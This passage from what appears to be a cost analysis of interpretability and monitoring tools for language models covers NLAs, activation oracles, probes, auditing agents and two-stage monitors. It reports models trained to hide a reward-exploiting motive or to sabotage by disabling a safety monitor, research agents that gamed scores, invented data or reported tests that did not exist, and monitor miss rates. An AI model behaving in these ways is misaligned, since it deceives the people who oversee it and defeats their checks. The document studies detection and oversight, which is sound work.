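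These transcripts were short, with median lengths of 74 to 264 tokens, so 5% meant roughly four to thirteen explanations. The ranking method was also trained on explanations of similar transcripts with the same kind of threat, so it may do worse on a long agent transcript where nobody knows what to look for. Even if reading 5% were enough for a 10,000-token transcript, a person would need over three hours to read the 500 explanations.

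Sampling tokens can miss what a model says openly in its response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained 50 random tokens per response to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested. On one test involving blackmail, this found less awareness than reading the response did, because the model wrote about its suspicion in only a small part of a response thousands of tokens long.

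Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighboring tokens and explaining the average. With windows of 64 tokens, a 10,000-token transcript needs 157 readings instead of 10,000. How well the relevant information survives averaging depends on how widely it is spread across tokens. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible and kept the cases where the model invented a result. Signs of the invention appeared throughout the made-up passage, so averaging helped until the window became longer than the passage. The concealed word showed up mostly at the start of the reply, so every increase in the window made it harder to find. Training the NLA partly on averaged activations reduced this loss at wide windows and did little harm to ordinary readings.

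Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the company is working to make them cheaper, so these prices may not last.

### Activation oracles

A researcher who already has a question doesn't need a full description. An activation oracle is a model that receives activations together with a question, such as whether a review is positive, and answers in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the prompt and add an activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each one, after its second layer:

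h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives every added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can handle activations from different layers without adjustment.

Training is entirely supervised. The oracle learns to answer questions about a hidden system prompt, answer yes-or-no questions about texts, and predict the words before or after the activations it receives. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples and trained only a small set of added parameters. This took 10 H100-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. Scaling either figure by the number of parameters gives about 35 GPU-hours for Gemma 3 27B, or roughly $100, which is about a seventeenth of what the NLA's reinforcement learning costs. A short answer also needs far fewer tokens than a paragraph.

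The oracles generalized well beyond their training. On models that had learned to hint at a secret word without writing it, the oracles identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

Activation oracles' answers depend too much on how the question is worded. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%, and some answers confidently made things up based on a cue in the question. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists vague answers as another fault and proposes using better training conversations and activations from several layers and tokens. Better training can't help someone who doesn't know what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's explanations mentioned a Russian-speaking user well before the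 reply. It is hard to think of a question that would have led an oracle to mention this, and an oracle asked directly about Russian might simply have agreed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared two starting points for training an oracle on Opus 4.6. One was NLA training, which teaches a model to interpret activations. The other was a simpler task called PastLens, in which the model receives an activation and reproduces the 1 to 50 tokens that came before it. PastLens needs neither summaries nor reinforcement learning. After the same question-and-answer training, the PastLens oracles were often as good as those that started from an NLA, though on one test the versions with the most PastLens training kept reproducing text instead of answering the question. Among the oracles that started from an NLA, the one whose NLA had not yet gone through reinforcement learning sometimes did best.

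Assuming 50 tokens per sequence, 3 million PastLens sequences would cost about $50 for Gemma. Spending on an NLA's reinforcement learning therefore seems to improve its unprompted descriptions, and teams that only want an oracle can skip it.

### Self-explanation of features

The cheapest method requires no training. A researcher inserts a vector into an ordinary prompt and asks the unmodified model what the vector means. If the vector is a feature's direction, the answer serves as a label for that feature. With an assumed 50-token prompt and 20-token answer per feature, Gemma could describe all 16.25 million features of the wide transcoder set for about $230, compared with $4,750 for labels from DeepSeek.

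The apparently large saving applies only to writing the labels. Someone still has to train the dictionary and test the labels, and scoring the whole set thoroughly cost about $169,000 with DeepSeek. Training the model specifically to label features doesn't clearly help, either. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding feature descriptions to their oracles' training and found the results too mixed to justify the complexity.

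### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, turn activations into words without having any model write about them. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would change the model's final activations, at the same token and later ones, averaged over many texts:

J_ℓ = E [ ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ ]

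words(h) = softmax( W_U × norm(J_ℓ h) )

J_ℓ is one matrix per layer, with 5,376 rows and columns in the running example. W_U is the matrix the model already uses to turn its last activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" at the right moments, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The model also uses what the lens finds. On questions with a hidden intermediate step, removing the lens's direction for that step changed the output about twice as much as removing the directions older lenses found.

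Fitting the lens takes one backward pass per dimension for each text, and each pass covers all layers. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis of the small model gpt2-medium, measured close to two operations per parameter per token in each pass. At that rate, fitting a lens for Gemma on the standard 1,000 texts of 128 tokens takes 3.7 × 10^19 operations. This costs $77 at the chip speed assumed so far, or about $260 at the lower efficiency observed in the analysis. Far fewer texts may be enough, since Gurnee and colleagues' lens beat the older ones with 10. The public collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* uses 25 texts per model, which would cost $2 to $7 for Gemma.

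Reading also takes little compute. Scoring Gemma's whole vocabulary at one layer takes about 5% of the compute the model uses to process the token. Scoring it at all 62 layers would take more than three times the model's compute, but scoring a watch list of 1,000 words at five layers takes only 0.1% of it. On gpt2-medium, the measured slowdown was at least about 1.2%, however short the list was.

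The lens covers only concepts that have a single-token name, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Two newer versions improve the readings with little or no extra compute per token. *R-lens* changes the rules of the backward pass, which produces fewer incoherent words in early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations and fit a matrix to each group. They then combine these into one matrix per layer, as in the original lens, using weights that mostly discard the bad matrices.

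### Compute against reading time

The table below compares the methods for Gemma 3 27B. The unit in the third column is the compute Gemma uses to process one token.

| Method | Fixed cost | Compute per reading at one layer | What a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide transcoder with scored labels | $3,100 per layer | 0.05 | 10 to 100 short labels |
| NLA | $2,000 to $5,700 per layer | 130 to 500 | 100 to 375 words of prose |
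| Activation oracle | $100 | About 20 | A short answer to one question |
| Jacobian lens | $77 to $260 for all layers | 0.05 | A ranked list of words |

The fixed costs are the estimates above, and we assume an oracle's answer takes 20 tokens. The transcoder and the lens need almost the same compute because the transcoder's dictionary happens to have nearly as many features as Gemma's vocabulary has tokens. But each direction in the lens already has a word attached, so the lens has no labeling cost.

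An NLA uses 2,500 to 10,000 times as much compute per reading as either of them. It saves human time, but how much depends on the alternative. If ten features are active and none has a label, a person who spends five minutes on each needs 50 minutes, while reading the NLA's paragraph takes 23 seconds. If the features already have good labels, reading ten of them takes no longer than reading the paragraph. The paragraph still has the advantage of connecting the ideas. The word "fake" in a lens reading could mean that the model is treating the prompt as a possible test or that the text is about forged paintings, and a person has to work out which.

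This suggests using the methods in sequence. A lens with a watch list could scan all 10,000 tokens of a transcript for almost nothing, and an NLA could then explain the tokens the lens flags. If the lens flagged 1% of them, reading the explanations would take a person about 40 minutes and cost $98, while the computing would cost less than a cent.

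## Research agents: the cost of a whole investigation

A label describes one part of a model and an NLA's explanation describes one activation, but neither explains, for example, why the model gives bad advice. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast episode with Goodfire's Dan Balsam, reports that models consistently say yes when asked whether the person who has had four drinks should drive home, since everyone else has had eight. A Goodfire researcher traced the answer to a single neuron whose activation rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough, and turning it up fixed the answer with no side effects. A scored label for that neuron, such as "number of drinks", would cost about a cent. The expensive part is finding which of a million or so neurons is behind the answer.

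This work is the Q × i term in the cost identity, the number of investigations times the cost of each. The earlier estimate for a person was 20 hours, or $3,000, per question. AI agents can now do some of this work.

### The agent's loop

An agent that investigates a model repeatedly sends it a prompt, inspects the activations behind the reply, forms a hypothesis, and writes new prompts to test it. When the agent is satisfied or runs out of budget, it submits a report. In one run from July 2025, an interpretability tool suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model.

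The agent has to reread the whole record of its work at every step, which affects the price. If each step adds a tokens to the record and there are k steps, then

input tokens ≈ a × k² / 2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens, 50 steps require 1.25 million input tokens and 100 steps require 5 million. Many providers charge less for repeated input, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count, but a long investigation still costs more per step than a short one.

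Even an agent that only labels features can use a lot of tokens. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne report long runs of 60,000 to 350,000 tokens. In several of them, the agent found a correct description partway through, kept refining it, and submitted a worse one.

### The auditing game

Measuring how often an investigation succeeds requires knowing the right answer. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) met this requirement in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* with an auditing game, in which one team trains a hidden objective into a model and other teams try to discover it.

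They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. Investigators win if they discover that all the odd habits share one motive, which is to exploit what the model believes are errors in its grader.

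*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams won. Assuming each team had four people working for three eight-hour days, a team cost $14,400 and each win cost $19,200. Halving the team or the time would halve both figures. The success rate is also uncertain, since three wins out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%. The same people can't play again to provide more data because they know the answer.

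Agents can repeat the auditing game as often as the budget allows. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. The researchers had used the same game while developing the agents, so these rates may overstate how often the agents would succeed on an unfamiliar model.

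Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a version in May 2026 that was harder in one respect, because some agents had no access to the training data. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the original paper. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs, while agents with other tools, including sparse autoencoders, did so in under 3%. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the NLA's explanations of the response, which described the habit as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none of its features connected the chocolate to the grader.

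The NLA didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual habits. But it raised the win rate of agents that could search all the training data, because those agents looked mainly in the later stages of training and tended to miss the fictional study. It didn't help agents that could search only the text from the first stage, because they often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately. An NLA is therefore a good choice for an outside team that has a model's weights but not its training text, such as any team outside Google that studies Gemma.

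### Cost per success

A low success rate multiplies the cost of every run. Let c be the cost of a run, v the cost of checking its report, and p the share of runs that succeed. On average it takes 1/p runs to get one success, so

cost per success = (c + v) / p

A run of the 2025 agents takes three to eight hours, according to Boyer's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a set of reading-group notes that summarize the work of the same name. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a cost of $22 per agent-hour, covering tokens and model training, on a different research problem. At that rate, a run would cost $66 to $176, with a midpoint of $121.

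| Agent | Success rate | Runs per success | Agent cost per success | With an hour of checking per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, single run | 13% | 7.7 | $930 | $2,080 |
| July 2025, combined runs | 42% | 24 | $2,880 | $3,240 |
| May 2026, with an NLA | 12% to 15% | 6.7 to 8.3 | $810 to $1,010 | $1,810 to $2,260 |
| May 2026, other tools | Under 3% | Over 33 | Over $4,000 | Over $9,000 |

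The success rates are published, but three other inputs are assumptions: the 2026 agents have the same run time as in 2025, the $22 rate applies to them, and each report takes an hour to check. Another assumption in the second row is that each combined report takes ten runs, the number in Boyer's notes. That row leaves out the cost of the agent that combines the runs.

Combining runs raises the success rate but triples the agent cost per success. If the ten runs were independent, at least one would contain the right answer about 75% of the time. The combining agent succeeds 42% of the time, so it seems to miss or discard many right answers. But it leaves a person one report to check instead of ten. At these prices, combining is cheaper once a proper check takes more than about two and a half hours.

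The NLA saves at least $6,700 per success compared with the other tools, and training one for a single layer of Gemma 3 27B costs $2,000 to $5,700. If the success rates carried over to Gemma, the NLA would pay for itself with the first hidden motive it helped to find. That is a big assumption, because the rates come from one model with one implanted motive, and from an NLA on a layer where the motive happened to be legible.

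### Telling successes from failures

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could grade every report because they knew the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 graded them with a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until it matched their own judgment on 22 reports. An earlier version of the grader had given too little credit to reports that proved their case from the model's internals. In a real audit, nobody knows the answer beforehand, so a person has to decide which reports to believe.

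A test by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gives some idea of how long an audit takes. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor, and added two harmless models. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations, starting from about 700 instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge all five models, and got every one right. At $150 an hour, the researcher's time would cost $60 per model.

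The automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs in its overall report and average scores. It had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of them, many of which showed other erratic behavior. The researcher recovered the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behavior. So a good part of the benefit of the two hours came from better aggregating evidence the agent already had, which a better agent could plausibly do too.

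The price is probably a lower limit for harder cases. The saboteurs didn't try to hide, and one of them mentioned its "hidden goal" in its reasoning. The researcher also only had to judge whether there was sabotage, not why. But the harmless models were unusually badly behaved, which made the comparison harder. Treutlein and colleagues note that the automated auditor would have caught all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the normal public model.

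### Shorter investigations

*AuditBench* uses 56 games instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behavior from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

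Each agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 25,000 tokens and made ten guesses about the behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, agents succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and did not use the model's internals. It had a second AI model write many varied fragments of text, which the target continued outside the usual chat format, where it was more likely to reveal what it had learned.

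If a run takes 50 steps and the tools' output is as long as the agent's own writing, it costs $6.88 at the assumed frontier rates or $0.36 at DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rates. All 11,648 runs in the benchmark would cost between $4,200 and $80,000, and no group of human auditors could repeat an experiment that large.

But a person has to test the ten guesses from each run. If each test takes 15 minutes, checking a run costs $375, and the cost per success is about $1,080 with chat alone and $660 with the best tool. The agent accounts for less than 2% of this. A better tool is therefore valuable mainly because it leaves fewer failed runs for a person to check.

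Tools that read activations did worse. On the easiest group of models, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on models with the stronger training against confession they lowered it by nearly four points. SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they did help with a model that was skeptical of AI regulation. Agents identified it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with the tools that generate varied prompts.

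Sheshadri and colleagues call the underlying problem a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool can find the right evidence but the agent fails to use it well. In a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, the SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems. Agents saw these but kept asking general questions about puzzles. Other tools distracted agents with false leads. For instance, steering a model toward honesty made it claim faults it didn't have.

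These results are consistent with the NLA's success in the auditing game, because the two tasks differ. *AuditBench* tests whether an agent can find out what a model does, which it can often do by provoking the behavior. In the auditing game, the agent had to find the motive behind the behavior, and the model had learned to conceal that motive. Teams would be wise to try cheap prompting first and to pay for access to the internals when they need to know the cause of a behavior.

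### The price of Silico

Goodfire sells a general research agent called Silico for $1,000 a month. The Cognitive Revolution reports that this buys enough credits for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, which works out to $23 to $46 each. Users can exchange credits for GPU time or bring their own cluster. At launch, Goodfire halved the price for the first two months and offered grants to AI safety and life sciences researchers. It hoped to reach ten to twenty experiments a week within a couple of months, which would halve the price per experiment.

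At the assumed staff rate, $1,000 pays for less than seven hours of a person's time. The podcast's host compared Silico with a researcher who costs $30,000 a month, based on a study suggesting that AI does work for about 3% of the human price. The comparison relies on that general ratio and doesn't measure what Silico's users get done. If a whole investigation takes five experiments and a person spends an hour reviewing each (both assumptions), the experiments cost $115 to $230 and the reviewing costs $750.

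The current price may not last, either. Balsam said that Goodfire isn't making significant money on individual subscriptions.

### How far agents replace researchers

Agents have done best on research problems with a clear score. In the experiment behind the $22 rate, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could reach in seven days of work. The agents closed 97% in five more days and 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. With eight-hour days, the two researchers' time would cost $16,800, so the agents closed four times as much of the gap for about the same money.

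The agents' best method worked well on new mathematics tasks and moderately on code, but gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Some agents also gamed the score. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it had the strong model copy that answer and ignore the teacher.

Later work transferred better. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude found fixes for ten kinds of bad behavior, and that the fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it had practiced on. On deception, the Claude agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance, compared with 20% for human researchers. The 28 people in the comparison had at most eight hours, which is very little for a research problem.

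Interpretability seldom offers a score like these. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that progress on automating it is likely, but only if the results can be verified automatically. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes what happens without such verification. Its agents sometimes invented data when a bug blocked them, presented weak results as meaningful, or took an obviously faulty accuracy of 100% for a breakthrough. But one agent, given a genomics model and an open-ended request for interesting features, rediscovered a feature that Goodfire's researchers had reported in a paper. Goodfire found that human checking was the main bottleneck and used other agents as critics to ease it. Critics can fail in the same way, though. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes evaluation agents that reported tests the code didn't contain.

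Goodfire's examples involve Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and agents have improved a lot since then. But even with better agents, people may still have plenty to check. Anthropic suggests that agents could make up for weak research taste by running many cheap experiments. The main bottleneck in alignment research could then become evaluating experiments rather than proposing them.

Agents can also lose evidence they have already found. On long runs, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent tended to leave its most useful observations out of the final description. Letting it save observations and recall them before writing consistently improved the result, so better tools can fix part of the problem.

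Answering a hundred questions about Gemma 3 27B cost $300,000 when people did all the work. At the prices above, agents and their human checkers would cost about $66,000 if the questions concerned only what the model does, as in *AuditBench*, and about $200,000 if they concerned hidden motives. Both totals assume that success rates on implanted behaviors also hold for natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that implanted behaviors may be easier to find, in which case investigating natural ones would cost more.

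## More models and more traffic: which costs recur

The prices so far are for a single model. They recur when developers change or replace the model, which raises M in the cost identity, and when users send more text through it, which raises T.

### How quickly models multiply

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, Sonnet 4 in May and Sonnet 4.5 in September, so tools for the current Sonnet had three or four months before they needed replacing or updating. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) worked with all three models in one project on screening conversations for dangerous requests. An early version of their system protected Sonnet 3.7, their first probe read Sonnet 4's activations, and the version they tried on live traffic read Sonnet 4.5's.

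Open models multiply much faster because anyone can modify them. When Google launched Gemma 3 in March 2025, it counted more than 60,000 variants of its Gemma models. Training an NLA for each would cost about $104 million at the Gemma 3 27B price of $1,728. Developers are unlikely to spend that much, since most variants are smaller than 27B and few have many users.

Some variants are quantized, meaning their parameters are stored less precisely so that they cost less to run. Others are fine-tuned, often with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training also produces checkpoints, which are snapshots of an unfinished model and can be worth studying too. The unexpected Russian replies described earlier came from early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6.

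### Probes after an update

A probe learns a direction in one model's activations, and updating the model can move the information the probe needs to a different direction. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions. The paper measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

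| Update | Median change in AUC | Probes losing 0.05 or more | Probes ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | None |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The damage also depended on what the probe was for. Across all updates, probes for personal information lost 0.05 or more in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from ones that only look unsafe.

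Most of the lost information was still in the activations, because probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the loss. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same text through the old and new versions and fits a matrix A that maps new activations onto old ones. The old probe, with weights w, then reads the mapped activation:

wᵀ(Ah) = (Aᵀw)ᵀh

The right-hand side shows that a team can multiply the matrix into the probe once, so the repaired probe takes no more compute per token than the original.

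The repair succeeded in all 111 cases that needed it. Duan set a low bar, counting a repair as successful if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, but the results were usually much better. Repaired probes for personal information reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.86, compared with 0.855 before the update. The repair has not been tested on larger models or after heavier retraining. If a million tokens are enough to fit the matrix for Gemma 3 27B, running both versions of the model costs about 22 cents, and almost all the cost of the update is staff time to check the result.

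A completely new model needs a new probe, but the training examples can carry over. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Beam, a Reflection AI model, on 2.1 billion tokens of conversation with about a million labeled passages. Some of the conversations came from other models. Running all this text through Gemma 3 27B would cost about $238, excluding the extra computation for attention on long texts.

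The labels are more expensive. A language model judged each passage together with the conversation before it. If that context averages half a conversation, reading every passage once takes 21 billion tokens, which costs $5,700 at DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's price. The actual procedure made several calls per passage. Most of the money therefore goes into labels, which can be reused for the next model.

Long texts can make retraining probes much more expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that including long texts raised the training cost 22-fold, because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the chips' memory. Kramár, Engels and colleagues designed probes that learn from short texts and still work on long ones, with similar overall accuracy. That design should benefit every new version of Gemini that needs a probe.

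### Dictionaries and NLAs after an update

Google DeepMind adapted its Gemma 3 dictionaries from the base models to the chat models, so at least part of the work of making a dictionary can be reused. But a dictionary made before an update may have no feature for what the update added, which is often what an auditor wants to find.

The auditing game with the fictional Oxford study tests this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents in the earlier version succeeded when their SAE was trained on the invented documents and failed when it was trained on other text. The SAE that Fraser-Taliente's team trained on generic text didn't help either. A team could add the new training data to the SAE's training set, but an outside team usually doesn't have that data.

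The evidence that NLAs can be reused across related models is encouraging but informal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but say they did not study this carefully. Anthropic typically starts an NLA from an early snapshot of a Claude model, and the NLA also appears to work on the pretrained model and other models derived from it.

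The researchers started the NLA in the auditing game from the model with the hidden motive, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the fictional study. Its success is therefore not evidence of transfer. An NLA started from the model before it learned about the study might have missed the motive, so a team looking for hidden changes may have to pay for a new NLA.

Studying only what changed between two models also saves money. One tool for this is a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both models' activations at once. Features that only one of the models uses are candidates for the difference. A crosscoder has about twice as many parameters as an ordinary dictionary, so training one as wide as the Gemma transcoders would cost roughly $570 per layer instead of $285. Assuming 1% of its 262,144 features differed between the models, a person spending five minutes on each of those would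 need 218 hours, at a cost of $33,000, compared with $3.3 million for reading every feature. NLAs can do something similar by describing the difference between two activations in words.

### The average cost per model

Suppose a tool has a fixed cost F and serves k variants, each of which needs an update costing u. Then

average cost per model = F/k + u

For an NLA on Gemma 3 27B, F is the $1,728 of reinforcement learning. The size of u depends on how well the NLA transfers:

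| Variants | No update | One hour of checking | One hour of checking and a fifth of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,728 | $1,878 | $2,224 |
| 10 | $173 | $323 | $669 |
| 100 | $17 | $167 | $513 |

F is based on a published training time, but the three values of u ($0, $150 and $496) are assumptions. Reusing one NLA is cheaper than training a new one for every variant if u is less than F × (1 − 1/k), which is $1,555 for ten variants.

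Sharing one NLA among more variants soon stops saving much. If each variant takes an hour to check, the per-variant cost u is more than half of the average cost by the twelfth variant. At $150 each, checking 60,000 variants would still cost $9 million, so somebody has to choose which ones to study.

F excludes the cost of the text summaries used to start an NLA's training, which was up to $3,875 for Gemma. The summaries describe texts rather than activations, so a team should be able to reuse them for any model.

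### The computing cost of reading a token

Traffic adds a cost for every token, and the tools differ enormously in how large it is. For each billion tokens that Gemma 3 27B processes, the added computing is:

| Monitor | Operations per token | Share of Gemma's own computing | Cost per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all layers | 667,000 | 0.001% | $0.001 |
| Narrow SAE, one layer | 176 million | 0.3% | $0.37 |
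| Wide SAE, one layer | 2.8 billion | 5% | $5.90 |
| Gemma 3 4B reading the text | 8 billion | 15% | $17 |
| A second Gemma 3 27B reading the text | 54 billion | 100% | $113 |
| NLA on every token | 7 to 27 trillion | 130 to 500 times | $54,000 to $208,000 |

The dimensions of the models and dictionaries are published, as is the number of tokens an NLA writes per reading (130 to 500). The chip speeds are the same assumed values as before. The NLA's price is higher than its number of operations alone would suggest because a model writes text more slowly than it reads it.

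Cunningham and colleagues give 377,000 operations for a probe on Gemma 3 27B, but they assume the model has 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each. It actually has 62 layers with 5,376 numbers each, which raises the count to 667,000. Either way, the probe takes almost no compute.

An SAE can use nearly this little compute if the monitor needs only a few features. In Google's dictionaries, each feature has its own threshold, so a program can compute just 100 chosen features, using about 1.1 million operations per token. That doesn't work for dictionaries that keep only the strongest features, because the program has to compute every feature to find the strongest.

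Another option is to run the SAE once per message. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026, *Circuits Updates*) averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. A 500-token message then gives one set of active features to read instead of 500. A judge model preferred these features 77% of the time as a full description of a turn. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time using these features, compared with 95% using ordinary features, which often capture exact phrases.

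### Why published savings differ

Published estimates of how much probes save range from a factor of ten to a factor of a million. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report savings of six orders of magnitude compared with medium-sized language models. Kramár and colleagues report savings of more than 10,000 times. In both cases, the probe reads activations that the monitored model computes anyway.

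The savings were smaller in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, which describes a system that finds names, addresses and other personal information in messages to the Japanese company's AI agents. The system was 10 times cheaper than using GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than using Claude Opus 4.1. Its SAE and classifier read a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B that ran beside the main model, so Rakuten had to pay for that copy too. Once the extra model is running, it can serve many more probes at little added cost, so F/k + u also applies here, with k as the number of probes.

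The amount of compute also depends on how often the second model checks a conversation. The conversations in Alfano and colleagues' test set average about 41,000 tokens and 19 passages. A language model that judges every passage along with all the text before it reads roughly ten times the length of the conversation. Alfano and colleagues assume that it can reuse 85% of this work from earlier calls, which leaves about one and a half times the conversation's length to process. Checking once at the end would take less compute but would be too late to interrupt the conversation.

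### What a probe costs on a real server

A probe needs very few operations compared with the model it monitors, but it also takes up memory and time on the server. Alfano and colleagues measured this with Beam running on four Nvidia B300 chips. Their probe uses about 688,000 operations per token, or 0.0015% of what Beam uses. With 64 users at once and the probe sharing one of the four chips, output fell by 4.8%. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, because the server held back every token until its score arrived.

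Moving the probe to a fifth chip reduced the loss to 0.6%, the figure in the paper's abstract. The extra chip costs up to $10.85 an hour, while 4.8% of the output of four such chips is worth about $2.08 an hour. Sharing the four chips is therefore much cheaper, unless one extra chip can score the output of several servers. If Gemma slowed down by the same 4.8%, its probe would cost about $5.70 per billion tokens. That is thousands of times the cost of the arithmetic, but a twentieth of the cost of a second Gemma.

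### A cheap first stage and an expensive second stage

A monitoring system doesn't have to choose between a probe and a second model. It can run the cheap monitor on everything and send only suspicious cases to the expensive one. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share p goes on to the second, then

average cost = c₁ + p × c₂

Cunningham and colleagues first tried this with two language models. The first cost a third as much as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the second model's cost is 1, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first model accounts for 77% of that. They then replaced the first model with a probe that costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5% of traffic, which cuts the average cost to about 0.055, an eighth of what it was. Both the 77% and the one-eighth figure match what they report.

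The new system cuts the cost about 40-fold compared with running one classifier on everything. A newer, more efficient classifier accounts for about a factor of three, and running the probe first accounts for most of the rest. The earlier system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which had no probes, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic says the new one adds about 1%.

The saving depends on p being small. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem itself. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. At those rates, even a perfect first stage would pass on at least half of the runs, so the second stage would cost at least half as much as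 checking everything. A team would then do better to accept the probe's flags or check a random sample of them.

A first stage can also lower accuracy, because the second stage never checks what the first one lets through. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk with two thresholds. The probe's classification is final when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the cases in between. This combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

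The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, so it can be low even when a system misses many attacks. The probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and Flash missed 21%. An operator who worries more about missed attacks should forward more cases and accept a higher bill.

If people review the final alerts, their time can easily cost more than all the computing. Cunningham and colleagues' system blocked 0.05% of exchanges. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, a billion tokens would produce 250 alerts, and reviewing each for five minutes would cost $3,125 in total. Running Gemma 3 4B as the second stage on 5.5% of the same traffic would cost 92 cents.

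### Monitoring 481 million transcripts

Goodfire calls using a second model to look for reward hacking "slow and prohibitively expensive" and illustrates the scale with an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. At 2,000 tokens each, which Goodfire treats as a low figure, the transcripts total 962 billion tokens. Processing them once would cost about $260,000 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $4.8 million with a frontier model. If the transcripts averaged 40,000 tokens, like the conversations in Alfano and colleagues' data, the costs would be $5.2 million and $96 million. "Prohibitively expensive" is therefore a fair description of using a frontier model on long transcripts, but less so of using a small model on short ones.

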